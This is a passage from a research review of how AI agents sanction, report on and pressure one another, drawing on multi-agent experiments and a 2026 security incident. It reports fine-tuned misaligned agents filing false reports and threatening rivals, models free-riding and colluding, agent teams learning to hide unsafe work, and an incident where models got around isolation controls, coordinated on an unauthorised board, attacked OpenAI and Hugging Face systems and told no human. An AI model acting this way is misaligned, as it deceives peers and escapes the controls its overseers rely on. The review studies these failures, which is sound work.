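In the social-media and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed mostly false reports, and aligned agents lost their places almost as fast as misaligned ones. One agent explained why it reported a direct competitor: "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few agents also threatened rivals in private messages or asked others to report them. Nobody had trained the agents to do any of this. Doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased the false reports, and the pattern also appeared with a second model, OpenAI's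 GPT-OSS-120B.

In the fishery, the same kind of agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that reporting an aggressive fisher benefits even a selfish agent, because overfishing harms everyone. A false report could benefit an agent in the fishery too, since removing anyone leaves more fish for the rest, but removing a heavy fisher leaves the most. Agents prompted to win at all costs did not make this distinction, and they filed so many false reports that most agents had been removed within three rounds.

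It is unclear how carefully the agents weighed their gains. In the social-media setting with 16 agents, each receives 4 votes on average, and removing one agent raises this to 4.27. With 64 agents, the average rises only from 1 to 1.016, a gain about 17 times smaller, yet the rate of false reports stayed roughly the same. Since agents gave up nothing by reporting, even a tiny gain could justify a false report, but Ye and Steinhardt also consider that the models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to how strong the competition is.

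### Checking reports and tracking who files them

One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. In a mechanism called Checked, a small language model read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and removed the agent only if it found a clear violation. This helped, but an agent whose report was rejected could file another in the next round. A stricter mechanism, Backfire, removed the reporter whenever the model rejected a report. This also removed honest agents that filed one mistaken report or whose accurate report the model misjudged.

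Ye and Steinhardt's other two mechanisms give each agent a reputation based on its past reports:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + \phi(f)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of reports that passed the check and $f$ is the number that failed. In RepVote, $\phi(f) = f$. In EscRepVote, $\phi(f) = 3(1 + 2 + \dots + f)$, so each failed report counts more than the last. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When agents report someone, the program adds up the reporters' reputations and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check, but an agent with a poor record needs other agents to report the same target or has to report it again.

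The two formulas differ in how many accurate reports an agent needs to make up for false ones and stay at 2/3:

| False reports | Accurate reports needed, RepVote | Accurate reports needed, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 |

Under RepVote, an agent can keep its full influence indefinitely while lying in a third of its reports. Out of 300 reports, 100 could be false, compared with 9 under EscRepVote.

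The next table compares the mechanisms by the ratio of the share of violators removed to the share of compliant agents removed. Removing agents at random would give a ratio of 1. "Trained" refers to the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code, and "told" refers to those explicitly instructed to misuse reports.

| | Social media, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Social media, told | Chatbots, told | Fishery, told |
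|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents that lied constantly, because every failed report removed one of them. With the trained chatbots, it did worse than random removal. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and misaligned agent, and in 8 of them it needed less checking than Checked did. Small differences in these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt replaced the 3 in EscRepVote's formula with 1, 5 or 7, the scores in one chatbot test rose and fell with no pattern, and they attributed this to chance.

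The score also doesn't measure deterrence. An agent counts as a violator if it broke a norm at any point in the run, so one that behaved well throughout to avoid removal counts the same as any other compliant agent. EscRepVote is better at identifying violators, but nobody has shown that it makes agents violate norms less.

### Agents that can avoid the penalties

Reports were free, but in public goods games agents usually give up tokens to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of such a game. In each round, every agent joined a group with sanctions or one without. It then received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens. They could keep these, spend 1 to give another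 member 1, or spend 1 to take 3 away from another member. Everyone would earn 52 tokens per round if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Joined sanctioning group | Average contribution | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
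|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

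The models that contributed most did not always earn most. Llama's agents contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o's but earned less. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, so Llama's contributions should have produced a payoff of about 51.2. Its agents earned 4.4 tokens less than that, which is about what one punishment per agent per round would remove, since each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished and lost almost nothing. Rewards did not change the group's total, because each one took as many tokens from the giver as it gave to the recipient.

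Llama's penalties may have helped to keep its contributions high, but we can't tell without a version of the game in which it could not punish. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the experiment on which this game was based gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

Peer penalties can't deter agents that are free to leave for a group without them. Agents running o1-mini mostly chose the group without sanctions and free-rode there. One explained that contributing nothing earned the most in that group because nothing enforced cooperation. Agents running o3-mini at medium reasoning effort always joined the group with sanctions, but they still contributed only about half their tokens and lost about 5 tokens each per round to punishment.

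### The same game with and without punishment

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) made the more direct comparison. Level-k players think a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with the same 20 tokens and returns as Fehr and Gächter's human groups. In one version, agents could also pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family.

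| Model size, billions of parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |
| People, for comparison | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |

Part of the gap between models and people comes from how much each contributed without punishment. People had almost stopped contributing by the last round, so they had plenty of room to increase. The 7-billion-parameter model was already contributing 15.56 tokens and could have added at most 4.44. This explains why the models could not match the human rise, but not why their contributions fell.

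The prompts may matter more. When Teo's agents decided how much to contribute, their instructions described the pot, past contributions and past earnings, but did not mention that others could punish them. They learned about punishment only when it was their turn to punish. They therefore had much less reason to expect a penalty than Fehr and Gächter's players, who knew the rules beforehand and could respond to the threat alone. The agents' weights also did not change during the game, so a penalty could influence them only through what they read.

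At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. In people, such antisocial punishment is partly revenge, but Teo found almost no link between receiving punishment in one round and giving it in the next. Poor targeting cannot be the whole explanation for the falls. The 3-billion-parameter model had the largest fall, though it punished high and low contributors about equally, and the largest model still had a small fall, though it punished low contributors more.

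The falls in contributions may not be reliable, because the results varied with the word used for the penalty. Teo called it a "deduction" in the main experiments, and also tried "fee", "points" and "punishment" without changing its size. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens depending on the word, a larger difference than any change in the table. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than without punishment. The results are good evidence that punishment failed to help these models under these prompts, but weak evidence that it made them worse.

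Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents differed in several of these respects. They knew about the sanctions when they chose a group, could see past sanctions, and were mostly based on more capable models. Their high contributions in the sanctioning group are consistent with the idea that a penalty works only if agents know about it. But agents chose whether to join that group, so those that did may already have been more cooperative.

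### Penalties in a shared fishery

Agents in these games knew exactly how contributions turned into payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents shared a fish stock and had to learn from experience how much they could take. In each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, looked at what a few others had done, and could give up some of its own wealth to punish one of them. The agents then proposed norms in plain language and voted for one.

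Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple agents that followed fixed rules, and the fish stock collapsed sooner when punishment was switched off after 15 rounds. They did not repeat this test with language models, which could punish in every version. Instead, they removed the vote, the information about which peers were doing well, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all versions. Groups that could vote but not learn from successful peers lasted 38.2 rounds when they started with selfish norms. The option to punish was therefore not enough to sustain a group, and agreeing on what to punish may have mattered more.

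The measure of success also puts punishment at a disadvantage. A run ended when the fish ran out or the first agent starved, and a penalty reduced the wealth of both the punisher and the target, so punishment that saved fish could still end the run by starving one of them.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents could write the penalties themselves. Five agents shared a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 fish per round to survive. They could propose laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. If a law capped catches, the game by default took back any catch above the cap. No agent had to give up fish to enforce the law, which removed the usual reason for second-order free-riding. The agents chose the penalties, but these were in effect institutional because the game applied them.

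Rehm ran each condition 40 times, using eight models. The table shows how often a group reached the end without anyone starving.

| Fish supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain with plentiful fish is uncertain. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm corrected for the six comparisons (p = 0.211). It also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. The laws could also redistribute fish or exile members, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. Catch limits made up 47% of all proposals, and about a third of them passed.

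When the fish supply was lowest, the lake could replace 28 fish per round, enough for four agents. Exiling one member early would have saved the rest. Agents often proposed exile, but they passed only 1.6% of the proposals when a preview named the agent who would have to leave. Exile here reduces the demand for fish and need not punish wrongdoing, but the votes still suggest that agents are reluctant to impose a severe penalty.

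Agents' willingness to exile a peer depended heavily on how Rehm presented the choice. In a separate test with one fixed law, agents approved an exile 8.3% of the time when the ballot named who would be removed immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. In another test, support for exiling a peer fell by 28 percentage points when he told voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposal provided. Telling voters that the exiled agent would not survive lowered support by only 10 points. Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents were willing to get rivals banned, but they were competing for reward and did not need a majority.

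The fishery experiments also suggest that reasoning itself doesn't cause free-riding. In Rehm's experiments with too little fish, turning on extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, mainly because agents then proposed and approved more exiles. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with plentiful fish, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lasted longer than all the other models.

### A written rule compared with sanctions

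Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, directly compared a stated rule with an enforced one, but their sanctions came from a central program, not from peers. In their simulated market, two language-model firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of several goods. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, each specialising in different goods, which keeps prices high for customers.

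The firms played with no rule, with a ban on collusion written into their prompts, or with public rules backed by sanctions. Under the public rules, the central program checked the market results for signs of collusion and applied the listed penalties. Each arrangement had 90 runs across six pairings of models.

Half of the runs with no rule ended in severe collusion, compared with 5.6% of the runs with sanctions, and the average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban brought no reliable improvement, so these models, like Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents, did not reliably follow a rule just because they had read it. The sanctions came with public rules and a record of enforcement, so some of the improvement may be due to this information rather than the penalties.

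The central program had no financial stake in enforcing the rules or in making false accusations. Peers would probably have been worse enforcers in this market, because each firm profits when the other holds back production, and the customers who pay the higher prices are not players. If the firms could penalise each other, they might well punish a partner for competing.

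## Will an agent report a peer's unsafe work when silence pays?

Peers can act only on unsafe work that somebody notices and reports. Ye and Steinhardt's agents reported one another readily, because reporting had no downside for the reporter and could remove a rival. Teammates who share a reward for every finished task have an incentive to stay silent, because a report that stops an unsafe task lowers their own reward too.

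Training on such a reward can teach a team to keep quiet even if no agent suggests a cover-up. Casheekar and Tangirala contrast this with two recent methods for training language models to disclose their own misbehaviour. In both, disclosure does not stop the task that earned the reward.

### Why learning can drift towards silence

In Casheekar and Tangirala's game, several agents witness each task, and a report from any one of them stops the task. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that kept quiet about unsafe work. The auditor has to be an outsider because the fines come out of the team's shared reward, so an agent that fined a teammate would lower its own reward too.

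Suppose all the agents share one policy, and each independently keeps quiet with probability $p$. If every task has $k$ witnesses, the team's expected reward is

$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp$$

where $B$ is the total benefit of the tasks and $D$ is the total expected cost of silence, including fines. A task goes ahead only if all $k$ witnesses keep quiet, which has probability $p^k$. An agent risks a fine whenever it keeps quiet, whatever the others do.

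With $B = 1$, $D = 1.5$ and $k = 4$, the team's reward is:

| Chance of silence | Expected benefit | Expected cost of silence | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 72% | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best if everyone always reports. But the agents learn in small steps, and the first steps away from silence lower the reward. If each witness's chance of staying silent falls from 100% to 99%, the chance that all four stay silent falls to about 96%. The team loses 0.039 points of benefit and saves only 0.015 points in expected costs, so training pushes the agents back towards silence.

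Occasional reporting is the worst outcome because one report is enough to stop a task, while the other three witnesses still risk fines. The reward is lowest at

$$p_* = \left(\frac{D}{kB}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

which is about 0.72 here. Above that point learning drifts towards silence, and below it towards reporting.

Universal reporting is better than universal silence whenever $D$ is above 1, but the trap disappears only when $D$ reaches $kB$, which is 4 here and would be 8 with eight witnesses. Adding witnesses gives the team more chances to stop unsafe work once agents report, but it also makes silence harder to unlearn.

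The trap also depends on when the auditor charges the fine. In the game, the auditor fines a silent agent even if a teammate has already stopped the task. Casheekar and Tangirala show that, in an example with two witnesses and no other costs of silence, the trap disappears if the auditor charges the same total fine only when an unsafe task goes ahead.

### Getting some agents to report first

Separate policies can also keep agents from reporting. Suppose four agents, each with its own policy, witness a task worth 1 point to the team, and the total expected penalty for silence is still 1.5 points. If the auditor divides this penalty evenly, each agent expects to lose 0.375 points by staying silent. While the others are silent, a report loses the team 1 point, so no agent learns to report.

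If the auditor concentrates its checks, one agent might lose 1.2 points by staying silent and the others 0.1 each. The first agent learns to report regardless of what the others do, because its silence can earn the team at most 1 point. Once it reports, the task no longer goes ahead, so the others gain nothing by staying silent, and even a loss of 0.1 is enough for them to learn to report.

Casheekar and Tangirala prove that this works for any grouping of agents into shared policies, if the auditor can win over the groups one after another and learning follows the exact expected reward. In one balanced family of games, the cheapest such audits cost exactly $k$ times as much when all agents share a policy as when each of a task's witnesses has a different policy.

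Real learning algorithms estimate the expected reward from samples, so the researchers also trained small neural networks. They used 24 arrangements of 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task. Each run began with agents that had learned to stay silent in training without audits and reported about once in 80,000 decisions. These agents had to learn to report in unsafe situations while letting legitimate work continue.

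The table compares four ways of training the agents, all with the same audit budget. In the shuffled groups, the researchers kept the group sizes and each agent's chance of an audit but changed which agents shared a policy. A run counts as a full recovery if the agents complete less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Full recoveries |
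|---|---|---|
| Witnesses of the same task in separate groups | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
| Shuffled groups | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| One policy for all, independent decisions | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| One policy for all, common random draw | Under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe work by 33.59 percentage points, but the results varied widely. Eight of the nine full recoveries came from arrangements in which the agents formed a ring. The audits were also designed for the separated groups. Redesigning them for the shuffled groups reduced the difference to 26.03 points, and also doubling both budgets reduced it to 4.78 points, which could be due to chance. Separation may therefore matter most when audits are scarce.

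The choice of whom to audit also had a large effect. In 24 new arrangements, all with separated witnesses, agents completed 57.41% of unsafe tasks when audits were designed to win over one group at a time. When the same budget was used to make silence as unprofitable as possible for every coalition of agents that might keep quiet together, they completed 99.62%, so a team can fail to learn to report even when a fine makes its silence unprofitable. With audits spread evenly, they completed 99.98%.

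Even the better audits led to full recovery in only 22 of 192 runs, partly because silent agents get little practice at reporting. In the first set of experiments, the initial networks had a median 82% chance of producing no reports of unsafe work in a batch of 512 training episodes. In a smaller set of runs with separated witnesses, training for four times as long raised full recoveries from 8 to 14 out of 24.

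Making agents less silent at the start did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers reset the chance of silence to 95%, teams with one shared policy returned to silence in all 72 runs, as the theory predicts. After a reset to 75%, most teams with eight witnesses per task ended up stopping legitimate work as well. Once teammates report a legitimate task, an agent that stays silent can't save it and still faces any other disadvantages of silence.

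### Deciding together

With the common random draw, agents still used a single policy, but one draw decided whether all of them reported or all kept quiet, so no agent could report while others stayed silent. The expected reward becomes $(B - D)p$, or $-0.5p$ in the example. It rises steadily as silence becomes less likely, and every run recovered.

The change in expected reward may not explain the whole improvement, because the common draw also changed how the algorithm explored and how large its updates were. The common draw also has a practical drawback. It makes the whole team report or keep quiet together, so a team with both unsafe and legitimate tasks would stop or complete all of them. This doesn't arise in Casheekar and Tangirala's game, where the tasks in a given situation are all unsafe or all legitimate.

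The auditor also must know which situations are unsafe and which agents witnessed each task. When the researchers designed the groups and audits using the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, unsafe completion in the separated groups rose from 51.20% to 66.45%. An auditor that could check every task might stop the unsafe ones itself, so reports are most useful when it can check only a sample.

The team is worse off reporting under audits than staying silent without them. In the example, its reward falls from 1 point to 0. The auditor must also keep paying for audits after everyone reports, whereas agents punish peers less often as unsafe actions disappear. Auditing therefore raises welfare only if the unsafe work would have done more harm to people outside the team than the team's loss and the cost of the audits combined.

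### Paying to uncover a hazard

An agent may have to spend effort finding something to report. In Malenfant's game, an agent that looks up the hazard in its partner's task gives up the 0.35 points for its own question and usually loses another 0.10. The partner must later choose among several options with visible values, one of which is the hazard. An agent that looked can post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Both agents then choose, and each earns 0.15 points for picking the most valuable safe option. If both do so, the pair earns one more point in total.

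Here a warning increases the team's reward, whereas in Casheekar and Tangirala's game a report eliminates that reward. The difficulty is that one agent bears the burden of giving the warning and its partner uses it.

The 45% threshold in the version with scripted partners is one case of a general rule. If looking costs $c$ and the agent receives a share α of the extra point, looking pays when

$$\alpha > 0.35 + c$$

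For example, the agent needs more than 75% of the point when the cost is 0.40. Malenfant tested nine costs and a range of shares, with 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often each model looked.

| Model | All choices where looking loses points | Loss of 0.05 points | Break-even | Gain of 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
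| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Nemotron, like Sol, followed its own payoff almost exactly, so a larger share of the team's reward could get either model to help. Fable helped almost regardless of its share. Opus usually followed its own payoff when helping would lose it only 0.05 points, but was more willing to help in some cases where the loss was larger.

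Arithmetic mistakes do not explain these differences, because every model identified the better-paying choice in at least 99.7% of test questions. In one explanation, Fable acknowledged that looking would lose it 0.05 points and wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Such explanations fit the models' choices but may not reveal what caused those choices.

### When the warning depends on others

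With scripted partners, an agent knew that its effort would succeed. When both agents decide for themselves, each agent's payoff depends on whether the other also looks. The table assumes that agents pass on and use warnings correctly and the pair shares the extra point equally.

| | Partner looks | Partner does not look |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent looks** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent does not look** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

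Both agents do best if both look, but an agent that looks alone loses points. Looking is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 90% likely to look too. If the deduction for looking is between 0.15 and 0.30 points, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

At the usual cost, Sol always looked and every pair succeeded. Opus looked 90% of the time, and 77.8% of its pairs succeeded. Fable looked 26.7% of the time, and none of its pairs succeeded. Fable's willingness to help at a loss therefore did not carry over to the full game, where it also had to write a usable warning and often failed to follow the required format.

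Some models looked less often in larger groups. As the group grew from two agents to ten, Opus's rate of looking fell from 90% to 14.7%, while Sol still looked 96% of the time. But only 68.9% of Sol's groups of ten succeeded, because all ten agents had to choose correctly.

Rewarding a team for good results can also train agents to stop looking. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to raise their score. With Muse, the share of pairs that succeeded rose from 22.2% to 100%, and looking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions told agents to avoid it.

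Muse's success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, and to zero when the least valuable option was always unsafe. Malenfant then tested instructions on cases that looked identical but had different hidden hazards, and gave credit for looking only when it improved the result. With instructions chosen this way, Muse always looked and every pair succeeded under all three patterns.

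### Two cases from 2026

Casheekar and Tangirala summarise a case study by Paglieri and colleagues of an experiment in which 100 AI agents worked as a research collective to prove mathematical conjectures. The first agent to get a proof of a conjecture past an automated checker received credit, and the conjecture then left the pool. A fraudulent proof could therefore deprive honest agents of a chance to earn credit, which gave them a selfish reason to object.

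Some agents complained about fraudulent proofs, but nobody was monitoring the complaint channel during the run. The agents also had no tool for removing fraudulent submissions, so the fraud continued.

The second case was a real security incident. In July 2026, models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

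Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried.

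The few agents that considered reporting gave several reasons for not doing it. Some thought it was not their job. Others saw no easy way to reach a human, but did not look for one. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, treating the other agents as a suitable authority.

Agents sometimes restrained one another through the board. When one asked whether it could email an outside researcher for access to data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

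The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents to search them, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. The search used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models tested. Some activity was also missing from the data, so the investigators could have missed an attempt to alert humans, but reporting was clearly not common.

The agents had separate tasks, so a team reward cannot explain this silence. They may still have seen a benefit in keeping quiet, since most of those that joined the attack hoped it would help them pass their tests. Agents were discussing the attack openly by 11 July, but Casheekar and Tangirala note that OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A report from any of the agents could have warned the company more than a week earlier.

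## When do peers push an agent towards unsafe actions?

Peers push an agent towards unsafe actions when they reward those actions or penalise the alternatives. The warehouse robot from earlier loses an average of 1.5 points each time it cuts a corner, so on its own it soon stops. If it joins a group of ten in which each of the other nine takes 0.5 points from any robot that refuses to cut corners, refusing loses it 4.5 points and cutting the corner only 1.5. It therefore learns to cut corners, although every robot would be better off if none of them did.

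### Punishment can enforce almost anything

The other nine robots have a reason to keep punishing if they also punish anyone who fails to punish, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) found in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose a robot gives up 0.2 points to punish a refuser. If it spares the refuser, it keeps those 0.2 points but loses 4 when the other eight punish it. Each robot therefore does best by obeying and enforcing the rule, whatever the rule requires, and since nobody refuses, the robots rarely have to punish.

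Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe second-order free-riding for rules that require cooperation. It would weaken a harmful rule too if there were no penalty for sparing refusers. A harmful rule also needs enough enforcers to get started. If only three robots enforce the shortcut, refusing loses 1.5 points, the same as cutting the corner, so at least four must enforce it to make the shortcut the better choice. But once everyone enforces the rule, all nine others punish a robot that stops cutting corners. Better learning would not help that robot, because the shortcut is its best choice as long as the others keep punishing.

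*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) presents a reinforcement-learning model with similar flexibility. Agents on a grid repeatedly choose a role and learn which one earns them most. A norm is a table that fixes how many points an agent in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another role. All agents apply the same table and cannot opt out, so the model rules out second-order free-riding by assumption.

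In one game, agents share a pasture. Greedy herding earns the most at first, so agents that learned alone chose it and soon used up the grass. In the other, hunters and foragers bring in food, but waste builds up unless some agents clean, and attackers steal food unless some stand guard. Cleaning and guarding earn nothing, so agents that learned alone did neither.

The lone learners did worst in both games. Agents with a suitable norm came closest to the best arrangement that a central search could find, and did better than agents that tried to maximise their neighbours' payoffs. Under one successful norm, in an environment with waste, hunters took 1.45 points from foragers and gave 0.60 to cleaners.

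The norms were suitable because the program selected them by their effect on the group's average payoff. It began with a random table, made small changes, and kept a change only if that payoff rose by enough to justify any extra rules. Yaman and colleagues point out that the right table can steer learning in any direction, and that a norm can bring high welfare or disaster depending on the environment. For example, a norm that turns farmers into soldiers protects a settlement under attack but wastes labour in a safe one. This warning follows from how the model works, but the reported results do not measure how much damage a bad norm would do, because they come from norms selected for high payoffs.

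Even this selection sometimes failed. In two of the five pasture environments, when the program favoured simple norms, only 4 of 30 and 7 of 30 searches found a norm that preserved the grass. An agent in these games is therefore safer under a well-chosen norm than on its own, but it might be safer alone than under a norm that suited earlier conditions. Testing norms against the group's payoff limits harm to the group, but not to outsiders. For example, a norm that helped firms collude would pass if the test counted only the firms' profits.

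### Punishing those who behave well

A group can punish members for following a rule that benefits the group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a version of Fehr and Gächter's public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. In one condition, players could anonymously give up 1 token to deduct 3 from another member. Herrmann and colleagues called a punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

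The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities, ordered from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
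| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Cities differed only slightly in how harshly players punished free-riders, but a great deal in how harshly they punished people who had contributed. In some cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where there was more of this antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90). In five cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

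This fits the earlier deterrence model, in which penalties work only if unsafe players receive them more often than safe players do. Even when penalties deter nobody, each token spent on them removes 4 tokens from the group. Players in Muscat contributed about as much without punishment as with it, so the option to punish made them worse off without making them safer. But in Boston, players who learned without penalties contributed only about half as much as those who learned with them.

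Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment in most cities. Players who had received penalties in one round punished more antisocially in the next, and the effect was clear in seven cities. They did not know who had punished them, but could guess that it was the high contributors, so anonymity doesn't fully protect punishers from revenge. Players may also have wanted to get ahead of others, or may have distrusted people who seemed too generous.

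Antisocial punishment was weaker in countries with a stronger rule of law and in countries where people more strongly condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The comparison covers only 16 groups of students, so it cannot show that good courts or civic norms reduce antisocial punishment, but it suggests that peer punishment works better alongside trusted institutions than as a replacement for them.

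Leaving revenge out of artificial agents would not remove the problem. Some foraging agents hit unmarked targets by mistake, and Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed false reports to get rid of rivals.

### Paying agents to work at a loss

Rewards can also leave an agent worse off than if it had learned alone. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with the method of Yang and colleagues, in which agents learn how much to pay one another. The thesis measures the exploitation of agent $i$ as

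$$e^i = \max(0,\; G^i_{\text{alone}} - G^i_{\text{paid}})$$

where $G^i_{\text{alone}}$ is the agent's return when all agents learn independently, and $G^i_{\text{paid}}$ is its return when they can pay one another, after counting the payments.

Chelărescu changed the two-player Escape Room so that the door was worth 1.1 points instead of 10. An agent still lost 1 point for pulling the lever. Independent learners stayed where they were and earned nothing. When agents could reward each other, one learned to pull the lever. The other then stopped rewarding it, but the first kept pulling. The table shows this result and one from Cleanup, where one agent cleans the river and the other collects apples. In the table, the worker is the agent that pulls the lever or cleans.

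| | Worker | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, learning alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape Room, with payments | −1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Cleanup, learning alone | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cleanup, with payments | 100 | −60 | 40 |

Population welfare rose in both games, so the total would not show that one agent had lost out. In the Escape Room, the lever-puller would have been better off learning alone. It should have learned from its losses to stop, but Chelărescu suggests that an agent can get stuck when payments end if it relied on them to find its policy.

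In Cleanup, the agent giving the rewards lost instead. This agent, the apple collector, gave away so many points that it ended up 65 points worse off than an independent learner. The cleaner was not stuck in the same way, because it stopped cleaning when the collector tried to give less. Chelărescu kept the original settings of Yang and colleagues, which count giving points away as almost no loss. This may explain why the collector gave away too much.

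To remedy this, Chelărescu let agents reject payments. In the Escape Room this ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning nothing. One difficulty is that the payer lost the points even when the other agent rejected them. Rejecting payments also doesn't directly address the lever-puller's problem, which was that the payments had stopped. Chelărescu proposes that recipients instead predict how accepting a payment will change their own later behaviour, as payers already do for the agents they pay.

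Pulling a lever is harmless, but an agent could learn a dangerous habit in the same way and keep it after the rewards ended. An agent that regularly tried alternatives would be more likely to notice that the habit was no longer rewarded.

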